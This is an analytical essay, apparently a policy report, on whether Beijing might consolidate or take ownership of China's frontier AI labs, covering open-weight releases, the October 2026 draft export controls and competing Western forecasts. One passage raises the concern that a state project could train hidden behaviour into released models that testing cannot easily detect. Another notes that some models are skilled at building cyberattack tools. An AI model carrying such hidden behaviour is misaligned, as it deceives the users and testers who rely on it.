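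Shanghai AI Laboratory already both builds and tests models on a small scale. Triolo argues that building models makes it a better tester, because thorough testing requires a model's internal data and earlier versions, which developers know how to use. That is a good reason to let its engineers examine other companies' models, but not to let them approve their own.

Licensing, testing and inspection therefore address these fears better than ownership would, and Beijing has not yet used them fully. The safety framework is voluntary, the state has not proposed putting independent monitors inside labs, and no testing body is publicly known to have a legal right to examine unreleased models. Beijing could change all three within months. Ownership would become much more attractive if inspectors found a model too dangerous to release but too useful to delete, because the Party would be reluctant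 to leave it with a private company.

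## What consolidation would mean for open-weight models

If Beijing took over the labs, it would have to decide whether they should keep releasing the weights of their best models. In 2026 the state began writing rules on open releases by private labs, and the October draft was lenient. A consolidated project would probably publish less, because the benefits of open weights come from having many outside users, while a project to build AGI would have good reasons for secrecy.

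### Why the labs publish, and why Beijing has let them

A lab that is short of chips cannot serve customers worldwide. But if it publishes its model's weights, a bank in Brazil can run the model on its own servers, and outside developers improve it for free. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones for the first time in 2025. Developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, and Singapore's national AI programme based one of its models on Qwen.

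Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Much of Nvidia's strength lies in CUDA, the software that most AI developers know how to use. Once a popular model is public, Huawei can tune its chips and software to run it well. But a lab could give Huawei the weights without publishing them, and a state project certainly would.

Beijing sees diplomatic value in open models too. In July 2026, 29 countries signed up in Shanghai as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Cheung and Wang compare to China's Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, with models in place of loans. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will also come to accept Chinese technical standards and rules. That seems optimistic, since a government can download and alter Qwen without following Beijing's other recommendations.

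The labs have their own commercial reasons for releasing open weights. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but its leaders changed their minds after R1 made DeepSeek famous. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that American customers "just don't accept your API" when it comes from a Chinese company. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. With open weights, customers can keep their data on their own machines.

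ByteDance and Alibaba still keep some of their models closed. Chinese media reported in January that Alibaba's engineers wanted to release weights in full, while its managers cared more about API revenue. The dispute may have been one reason the cloud division's technology chief left. Alibaba and ByteDance can both sell closed models through their large cloud businesses. A start-up that grew big enough to do the same might stop releasing its weights even without an order from the state.

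The security argument for allowing open releases depends on China being behind. A senior Z.ai engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing changes little, because few outsiders have the compute to run the biggest models at a dangerous scale. The one country that does, the United States, already has stronger models. This reasoning would fail if a Chinese lab built AGI first and published it, because American companies, with several times as much compute, could run more copies of it than China could. The argument therefore weakens as Chinese models improve, whoever owns the labs.

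### From a court roundtable to a draft rule

Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control at a May 2026 roundtable on open-source AI held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file with a regulator. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would either withhold core technology that affects national security or publish it only within strict limits. Another scholar, Huang Li, has proposed a list of models that nobody may publish, such as those whose weights would help someone make biological weapons.

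On 7 July Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the talks covered restricting foreigners' access to these models, including unreleased ones. Officials also suggested treating the theft or leaking of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

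Moonshot nevertheless launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed it.

On 16 October, MOFCOM and the science ministry formally proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports, in Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest solar power and biomedicine. The catalogue has existed since 2001. In August 2020 the ministries added recommendation algorithms to it, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok while ByteDance stayed private.

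The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with MOFCOM before exporting any listed technology, giving the recipient, the country, the technology, its purpose and the expected value. This applies to exports already under way and to deals that pass control of technology in China to a foreign owner. It would therefore cover a future deal like Meta's purchase of Manus if the technology were still in the country.

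DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. An English report, AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), described this as state approval. The Chinese wording, which Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reproduces, says only that the two companies completed the registration procedure, then released technology as open source and licensed it for use abroad. It doesn't name the technology. On 20 October DeepSeek open-sourced the software it uses to run its models, so its registered release may not have been a new model.

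The labs seem to have influenced the draft. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) reports that officials began work on it in the first half of the year and consulted leading companies. Two Dacheng lawyers who joined the discussions said the technical criteria had changed since a version several months earlier and the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. State media has an obvious interest in saying this, but the change between July and October supports it. Officials talked in the summer about limiting foreign access to the best models, but then exempted online access altogether.

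On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. The comment period closed on 15 November, and it is unclear whether the ministries had settled the final text by early December, so the terms below come from the draft.

### What the draft would ban and restrict

The draft would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict another 26, which companies would need a licence to export. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) lists two kinds of AI system among the bans: large models trained on China's "core data", and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Core data is the most sensitive category in Chinese data law and covers data vital to national security and the economy. The draft would also ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious software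 and keeps altering it.

The restricted items include models trained on "important data" (the next category down) and AI that helps people find weaknesses in software. The rules on data apply to models of any size. The draft also covers some AI hardware, including designs for chips and the fast connections between chips in large clusters.

For models in general, Yuyuan Tantian gives three examples of numerical thresholds:

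- more than 10²⁶ operations of computing
- more than 2 trillion parameters
- performance among the top ten in the world.

The post doesn't say whether a model needs a licence if it passes one of these thresholds or only if it passes all three. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) summarises the draft as restricting models with more than 2 trillion parameters, which suggests that size alone is enough.

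What happens to a restricted model depends on how it leaves China. A MOFCOM spokesperson explained the main cases in answers CCTV News published on the day of the announcement.

| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through an API, app or website | No licence needed |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No licence needed |
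| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Installs it on the company's own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Exports technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry says automatic licences will let exports go ahead almost as soon as a company reports them. It also promises easier terms for technology that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for joint work, according to Xinhua.

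The exemption for online access makes sense as a way to keep control, because a foreign customer who uses an API never receives the weights and the lab can end that access. The leniency towards open releases is harder to explain on security grounds, because publication is irreversible. Chen's plan would have required a security assessment for frontier releases, while the draft requires little more than notice. Beijing evidently still values the reach of open models more than it fears their misuse, though it now wants advance notice of major releases.

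The export bans matter more for a state project. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes the banned models as those trained with "national key sensitive data". If Beijing gave DeepSeek detailed power grid records that counted as core data, and the company trained its main model on them, it could no longer export that model, even if its ownership had not changed. A lab that wanted both government work and foreign users would have to train two models.

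### How a model like Kimi K3 would fare

The controls would not affect Kimi K3 itself, because its weights have been public since July. Suppose Moonshot now finishes a successor of the same size, 2.8 trillion parameters, but has not yet released it.

Officials would first check the training data. If Moonshot used core data, it could not export the model, and if it used important data, it would need a licence. A model trained on ordinary web text, books and code would probably avoid both rules. The successor is also a general-purpose model, so the ban on agents for defence and government would not apply.

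At 2.8 trillion parameters, the model is well over the size threshold. The compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations is much harder to reach. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Most large Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 used 32 billion out of a trillion and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The new model would need more than 30 times as much training compute as K2 to pass the threshold.

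Few Chinese labs could spare the computing power for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. DeepSeek's reported stock of 20,000 comparable chips would need around 145 days to reach 10²⁶, even if they did nothing else. For now, the size threshold will therefore cover many more Chinese models than the compute threshold. But a lab could easily avoid it by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters. Size is also a poor guide to danger, since a smaller model can be better at breaking into computers than a larger one.

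The top-ten threshold would cause the most argument. When K3 was released, it ranked first on a leaderboard for building web interfaces, but no Chinese model ranked in the top six on the GDPx professional tasks in November. A model's rank could also change if officials counted only each company's best model, because American developers often have several versions near the top. A model could also drop out of the top ten while its maker waited for a decision.

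Suppose size alone makes the successor a restricted model. Moonshot could still sell API access to it worldwide without a licence. If a German carmaker wanted a private copy on its own servers, Moonshot would have to apply for an ordinary licence. But if Moonshot published the weights under an automatic licence, the carmaker could download them. The draft therefore makes it easier to give a model to everyone than to sell it to one company. This is odd for a security rule, but it suits a government that wants Chinese models to spread.

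### Releases under three arrangements

If the labs stay private and the draft becomes law, most releases should continue much as they do now, with each lab deciding what to publish based on its own business interests. Competition encourages openness, because a lab that holds back a good model risks losing users to a rival that publishes one. Z.ai's move toward openness after R1 is an example. The state could still tighten the rules quickly. Replacing automatic licences with ordinary ones and then delaying the applications it disliked would end frontier releases without any change of ownership.

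A consolidated project would not face the same competition at home. It might still publish older models to keep foreign users and support China's diplomacy. If it trained a new model every six months and released the previous one each time, the best public Chinese model would be 12 to 15 months behind American ones at release, because Chinese frontier models are already about six to nine months behind. Many developing countries would still find such a model useful, particularly if it were cheap to run. Developers who needed more capable models would switch to any company outside China that published one.

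Huawei would lose little under this arrangement, because the project could give it the newest weights privately. The damage to trust abroad would be greater. Foreign companies could still run the models offline, but they might worry that a state project had trained hidden behaviour into them, and testing can't easily rule that out. Foreign governments would also know less about Chinese progress. American and British testers can now examine models such as K3 within weeks of release, but after consolidation they would be studying the project's previous model and guessing at the current one.

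A secret project that published nothing would protect its methods best, but it would give up outside developers, foreign users and much of what China has offered the members of its new organisation. Chinese models already abroad would go out of date. Chinese factories and hospitals would also suffer unless the project let them use its models, and a model with millions of users at home would not stay secret for long.

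Beijing could avoid most of these losses by leaving some labs out. It might move DeepSeek's best researchers into a secret project while Alibaba and Z.ai kept publishing. Chinese open-model releases would then look almost normal, so their continuation would not rule out a state project.

If Beijing consolidates the labs, it will probably publish older models, at least at first. That would preserve much of the diplomatic benefit and keep the newest methods secret. Full secrecy would become more attractive if the project produced a model that could do most AI research by itself, because even an old version might then help a rival with more chips.

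### If the releases stopped

If the labs stopped releasing open-weight frontier models, that would be a sign of consolidation, because they have strong reasons to publish and a merged project would have fewer. But it could also have other causes. Z.ai and MiniMax have public shareholders who may want more revenue from closed models. Regulators might adopt something closer to Chen's stricter tiers after a serious cyberattack. Washington was already discussing bans on open models from particular countries by July, and a ban that closed the American market would give the labs less reason to publish.

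Which labs stopped publishing weights, and when, would help distinguish these causes. If one lab closed its newest model and advertised a paid API, the reason would probably be money. If every lab stopped publishing weights in the same month but kept selling online access, the best explanation would be a new licensing policy, since the draft treats publishing weights and selling access differently.

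It would be more suspicious if several labs stopped publishing and also withdrew their newest models from online customers. That would cost them revenue, and the October draft doesn't require it. Even then, the state might only have ordered private companies to restrict access, as Washington briefly did with Anthropic's Mythos 5. Evidence that the same labs had begun to share chips or research staff would make consolidation a much more likely explanation than a ban on releases.

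## How Western forecasts differ, and why

Western analysts' forecasts range from a merger of China's labs in 2026 to a long period of competition under state guidance. Few analysts give probabilities, and they use "nationalisation" to mean quite different things. The 2026 merger, the most dramatic forecast, is early enough to check against events.

### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about AI progress by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, American chip controls and a lack of government support hold China back. By mid-2026 it has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its best company, the fictional DeepCent, is six months behind the American leader. The General Secretary distrusts software companies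 and prefers factories, but Party hawks warn him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he begins to nationalise AI research.

The process takes about a year. At first the companies only share ideas while they finish their own projects. By the end of 2026 they share model weights and divide the work, so that one data centre might train a new base model while another runs experiments. Eventually all the best researchers join a collective that DeepCent leads, and move to a secure site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The collective uses almost half of China's AI compute from mid-2026, and over 80% of new chips go to Tianwan. The group's essay *Why America Wins* uses higher shares. By February 2027 the site holds 40% of the country's AI compute and has cut its outside connections, so American cyberattacks do it little harm. Beijing therefore has a reason to consolidate besides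 pooling chips, because one guarded site is easier to defend than seven companies.

The table compares the scenario with estimates and events covered earlier.

| | Scenario | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| China's AI compute, in H100 equivalents | 1.5 million in mid-2025, 3 million in mid-2026 | About 2 million at the end of 2025 |
| American compute as a multiple of China's, 2027 | 7 | 6 or 7, unless Washington enforces its controls more strictly |
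| Lag behind the American frontier | About six months in mid-2026 | Six to nine months in late 2026 |
| Chips going to one national site | Over 80% of new chips from mid-2026, over 90% by the end of the year | No such site is publicly known |
| Cooperation between labs | Shared weights and divided tasks by the end of 2026 | Separate training runs and competition for chips |

The scenario was about right on the numbers but wrong on the politics, at least on timing. The miss is more informative because China had roughly the compute and the lag that alarm its leader in the scenario, and he still did not merge the labs. This may be partly because the chip shortage became easier to manage. Graylin and colleagues found in July 2026 that Chinese labs still wanted more high-end chips but had reorganised their work around the shortage, which was no longer a crisis. Open releases also let the labs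 share some of the information that the leader has to order them to share in the scenario, although the Americans get it too.

The closest real counterpart to Tianwan is the data centre that DeepSeek reportedly plans in Inner Mongolia, with 160,000 Huawei chips. In the scenario, China adds about 1.5 million H100 equivalents in a year. Tianwan's four-fifths share of that is 1.2 million, so DeepSeek's data centre would be about an eighth of the size even if each of its chips matched an H100.

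One fair defence of the AI 2027 scenario is that all of its events are running late. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the forecast pace. In the scenario, nationalisation begins about 15 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would begin after about 23 months, in March 2027, so a merger would not be overdue yet.

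But that calculation holds only if Beijing reacts to AI progress on a fixed timetable. By December its leaders had seen Mythos, Xi had warned about losing control of AI, and the US had tightened its chip rules. A leader as easily alarmed as the one in the story would have had plenty to react to. The evidence is therefore strong against a merger in mid-2026, but much weaker against one in 2027 or 2028.

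Eli Lifland, one of the five co-authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they tried to make the most important points, such as the timing of AGI and the involvement of governments, match what they thought most likely, then added specific details they knew were individually improbable. By that standard, the power plant is a detail, but Beijing taking charge of AI research looks like one of the main points. *AI 2027* gives no probability for it.

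The story also treats the two governments differently. In February 2027, American officials consider nationalising their leading lab, but the president holds off after his advisers, who run technology companies, warn him that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". China's leader hears no such warning in the story, although Beijing has the same reason to worry about losing researchers and slowing its best company. This is close to the assumption The Cairo Review criticises, that Beijing could take over its labs whenever it liked.

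The authors' revisions since publication have mostly been to their dates for AGI. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. They now track the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had again moved slightly earlier. No post that AI Futures Project had listed by early October has a title that suggests a revision of the China story.

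AI Futures Project's next big scenario, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 and is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group is therefore promoting a cause as well as defending a forecast. Lifland said the authors had hoped that a story would make the danger feel more pressing than an abstract argument would, and a sudden merger of China's labs has that effect. However, the group has also published its own forecasting errors.

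FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original *AI 2027* timelines, has become less sure that China matters so much. Its *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026) found that American events had followed the scenario uncomfortably closely, including a Pentagon threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. But China was "noticeably absent", and FutureSearch lowered its estimate of China's future role, though it admitted that it might not know what China was doing. The estimate may also be out of date, since it predates GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

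### Steering before seizure

The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay expects Beijing to build a "strategic exoskeleton" of state computing platforms, procurement, standards and joint projects around companies that stay private. It warns of gradual over-steering in China, in which this structure becomes so heavy that it slows the labs without any decision to nationalise them.

The essay lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures. Three of them were at least partly present by December.

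| Condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One lab or model becomes indispensable and the company resists state guidance | Not met. Seven labs offer broadly similar models, and none is known to have defied a serious order |
| A major safety or political incident, such as serious cyber misuse, help with biological weapons or social instability | Not met. The best-known break-in of the year involved American models |
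| War, an acute crisis over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten access to compute | Partly met. American rules now restrict the data centres abroad that Chinese labs rent |
| An American or allied lab crosses a dangerous threshold while China depends on firms whose interests differ from the state's | Partly met. Mythos worried the state security minister, but the labs' interests have not visibly clashed with Beijing's |
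| Beijing loses control over compute because labs use foreign data centres, clouds or capital | Partly met. Remote access supplies perhaps a quarter of China's AI compute, but Beijing seems to tolerate it |

Even if these conditions were fully met, Beijing would probably start with measures short of expropriation. The essay lists, in no particular order, tighter licensing, government access, control of compute, partnerships with state enterprises or national laboratories, and limits on foreign access to models. Formal nationalisation would come last, if these measures had failed or one company had become both central and unmanageable.

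Events since June fit this forecast well. Beijing drafted export controls on AI and state-owned companies bought small stakes in DeepSeek, but no lab changed hands. However, the forecast is fairly hard to prove wrong, because it has no dates or probabilities and covers almost everything Beijing might do short of seizing a company. Its conditions are also so broad that three could be partly met and we still wouldn't know whether a takeover was any closer.

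The essay argues for an American-led system of AI governance that includes China, and criticises Anthropic for treating safety and American dominance as one cause. That argument is easier to make if Chinese labs are supervised private companies than if they are arms of the state. Even so, the essay gives much more detailed evidence than *AI 2027* on how Beijing governs companies.

### ChinaTalk's odds

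*China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 article in the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the clearest probabilities. It presents three stories about what would happen if Z.ai built a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

In "let it rip", Z.ai publishes the weights as usual. Officials discover afterwards how good the model is at breaking into computers, and tighten licensing for later models. In the second scenario, the release is modelled on Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos to selected partners first. Ministries and important state enterprises get access, then large technology companies and, after long delays, everyone else. In the third, the "black box", the state keeps the full model and lets Z.ai sell a weakened version.

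Three of the writers gave odds for all three stories.

| Writer | Let it rip | Selected users first | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Average | 33% | 52% | 15% |

Schneider and his colleagues call the black box "nationalisation", but in it Z.ai keeps its name, its consumer business and apparently its shareholders. The state gives it a lucrative contract, installs its model inside government and persuades other labs to sign over much of their compute. This amounts to mandatory access and considerable consolidation, but not formal absorption. The odds also apply only once a Chinese lab has a model like Mythos. Schneider and his colleagues should therefore put the chance that Beijing will take legal ownership of a lab in the next couple of years well below 15%, unless they see a likely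 route to ownership outside the three stories.

Schneider argues mainly that Xi learned from the crackdown on technology companies that the state can't produce the breakthroughs needed to keep up with the frontier. He expects tighter regulation and more minority state investment over the next two years. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast from the same month, Zakaria added that Beijing would have to know a model was exceptional before seizing it. He doubted that regulators test for hacking or biological skills, so the lab would have to tell them what the model could do, and they would have to believe it.

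Irene Zhang, who wrote the black-box story, thinks a secret model is more likely than people assume. In the podcast she said that China can take one lab's model without losing much because it has so many other labs. If Beijing kept Moonshot's next model for itself, Z.ai, Alibaba or ByteDance would eventually build something similar and could win back users abroad. She also doubts that regulators are as ignorant as their written rules suggest, since they probably talk to the labs all the time. In the article she argues that hiding a model is easier than hiding a mine or a factory, but that there are too few top researchers to staff a secret lab from scratch, so Beijing would have to absorb part of an existing one.

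Zhang makes a good point about the number of labs. Most of the drawbacks of a takeover would be much smaller if Beijing took only one company. But the other founders would see that Beijing had taken the most successful lab, and might decide not to build anything as good.

Events since July favour the first story slightly. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. If Z.ai's newest open model really builds cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, as the House Homeland Security Committee reported, then China already has an equivalent of Mythos on one important skill, and it is free to download. In the black-box story, the CAC demands indefinite exclusive access to new models in September 2026, and no such rule is publicly known. That date was a narrative choice, though, so the lack of a known rule is only weak evidence against that story.

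These three estimates are not really independent, because the writers debated the question with one another, but few other forecasters have given numbers. In a related question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), 82 forecasters put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 20%. The questions about China and the US define control differently, so the figures don't show that a takeover is likelier in Washington than in Beijing. But they suggest that forecasters don't see a takeover as a uniquely Chinese risk.

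### Forecasts that leave ownership out

Anthropic's paper on 2028, published in May 2026, contains two scenarios that depend on American policy. In the first, Washington closes the remaining gaps in its chip controls and stops distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China doesn't match that year's American breakthroughs until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington does too little, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese companies also use cheap models and older chips to win customers in poorer countries.

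Beijing does not nationalise a lab in either scenario. The paper treats the labs as already under the Party's control. It assumes, for example, that if a Chinese lab had built Mythos first, the Party would have had first access to it. The lab's ownership would then make little difference to the danger for the United States. The assumption about access may be right in a crisis, but nobody has shown that the Party routinely gets early access to unreleased models.

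Anthropic would benefit directly from the policies it recommends. Its preferred scenario also leaves out how Beijing would respond to falling two years behind. A widening American lead and a severe chip shortage would bring The Cairo Review's third and fourth conditions much closer to being met. Beijing could therefore be most likely to merge its labs in the scenario Anthropic prefers. Anthropic could still be right about the length of the lead if the merger failed to speed up the labs.

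Yu's September 2026 essay in the Made in China Journal describes the present system more than it predicts the future. Yu calls the system managed pluralism, because many companies compete on a stage that the state has built. Since 2022, a national programme has been moving computing from the crowded east to provinces such as Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia, where land and power are cheaper. Officials plan power stations and data centres together.

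This is nearly the opposite of the site at Tianwan, on the east coast. Beijing has spent years spreading data centres across the country, and would have to reverse that policy to put most of its chips in one place. But managed pluralism also gives Beijing some of what it would need to consolidate. If the state controls the power supply and has a say in where the data centres go, it can later decide whose models they train. Yu's account explains why Beijing has not needed to own the labs, but doesn't cover what it would do if it thought AGI was a year away.

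### Where the disagreement comes from

Much of the disagreement is about the meaning of "nationalisation". Suppose Beijing sends most new chips to DeepSeek in 2027 and makes other labs lend it their best researchers, while Liang and the other founders keep their shares. *AI 2027* could reasonably say that its forecast had come true a year late, and the Cairo Review could say that Beijing had steered its labs without seizing them. Both would be right in their own terms, because the process *AI 2027* describes, which counts as consolidation on the ladder of control, does not obviously require the state to buy anything.

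Analysts who agree that AGI is close can still disagree about what Beijing will do, so timelines explain less of the difference between forecasts than one might expect. The Cairo Review suggests that AI able to improve itself without human help may be less than a year away, sooner than Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder, yet it expects Beijing to steer the labs rather than take them over. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and doesn't mention a takeover.

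The forecasts differ more on how the Party would respond to fear of falling behind. In *AI 2027*, a leader who feels he is losing centralises control. Carnegie Endowment researchers described a cycle in which Beijing instead loosens control when it feels behind. No government has yet faced a rival with AGI, so that pattern may not hold. But it is evidence of how Beijing behaves, whereas the hawks who persuade the General Secretary in *AI 2027* are fictional.

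Official texts rarely settle whether Beijing would absorb the labs. In its summary of Johnson's article, the Jamestown Foundation (2025) describes frontier breakthroughs as a way for the state to secure "sovereign control of general intelligence", alongside wide use of AI in the economy. Taken literally, that phrase makes state ownership a natural next step. The Cairo Review draws the opposite conclusion from other official phrases, such as "self-reliant and controllable", which it reads as a demand for less foreign dependence and for systems that the state can govern and private companies can supply.

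Even a classical quotation can support either view. Xi ended his July speech in Shanghai with a line about adapting to changing circumstances, which Zhang traced in ChinaTalk's podcast to a court debate of 81 BC on salt and iron. The Han dynasty had already made both industries state monopolies, and the debate was about whether to give them up. It mostly kept them. Zhang thought the industries had been largely private, like AI today, with the state deciding how much to extract from them. The actual history would be a much more ominous parallel, but Xi probably chose the line simply because he liked it.

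Professional background matters too. Forecasters who study AI tend to start with what a race would require, such as chips, secrecy and speed, and then ask which government could supply them fastest. China specialists usually start with how Beijing has treated Alibaba, Huawei or the chip industry. The AI forecasters have been good at predicting quantities such as China's compute, but worse at predicting what happens when commercial motives conflict with what a race would require. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and finds that the essay's clearest miss was expecting open-source models to fade. Chinese start-ups had strong business reasons to keep publishing them.

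China specialists have the opposite weakness because they draw on precedents from payments, shopping and chips, none of which involved technology that could do its own research. If AI becomes able to do that, those precedents may be a poor guide, and Schneider himself expects Beijing to change course if a model frightens it. The two groups also overlap, since Zhang, a China specialist, makes the best case for the black box.

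### What would tell the forecasts apart

The next table places each forecast on the six-rung ladder. Rung four is compulsory access and directed work, rung five is consolidation, and rung six is legal ownership.

| Forecast | Expected rung | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Five, from mid-2026 | Most new chips go to one project, and rival labs' leading researchers join it | The labs still train separate flagship models on their own chips at the end of 2027 |
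| The Cairo Review | Two to four, with parts of five; six only as a last resort | A serious shock leads to new licensing or access rules but no takeover | Beijing buys out or seizes a cooperative lab while milder tools are working |
| ChinaTalk's most likely story | Four | Ministries and state enterprises get a powerful model months before the public | A lab publishes a model as strong as Mythos overall, without a state test |
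| ChinaTalk's black box | Four to five | A lab sells only a weakened model, and rivals hand over compute | Several labs publish models as strong as Mythos |
| Anthropic | Not stated; assumes state access close to four | Officials get new models before release as a matter of routine | Officials learn what a model can do only after its release |
| Yu | One to three | New labs keep appearing, and cities keep backing rivals | Beijing tells cities to stop funding labs outside a national project |

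Some of these signs would become public much sooner than others. A change in who gets Huawei's chips would probably reach the press within months, because the companies that got fewer would have to delay their models. State access to an unreleased model could stay hidden for years.

Censorship might also give an early warning. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* suggests that if Beijing came to see AGI as a critical security matter, it would block foreign AGI forecasts more consistently and allow less varied Chinese commentary on AI. In late 2026, Party journals were still publishing different views, from warnings about human survival to complaints that people were mystifying a tool. If those differences suddenly disappeared, the leadership might have settled on a view of AGI, but it would not necessarily have decided who should own the labs.
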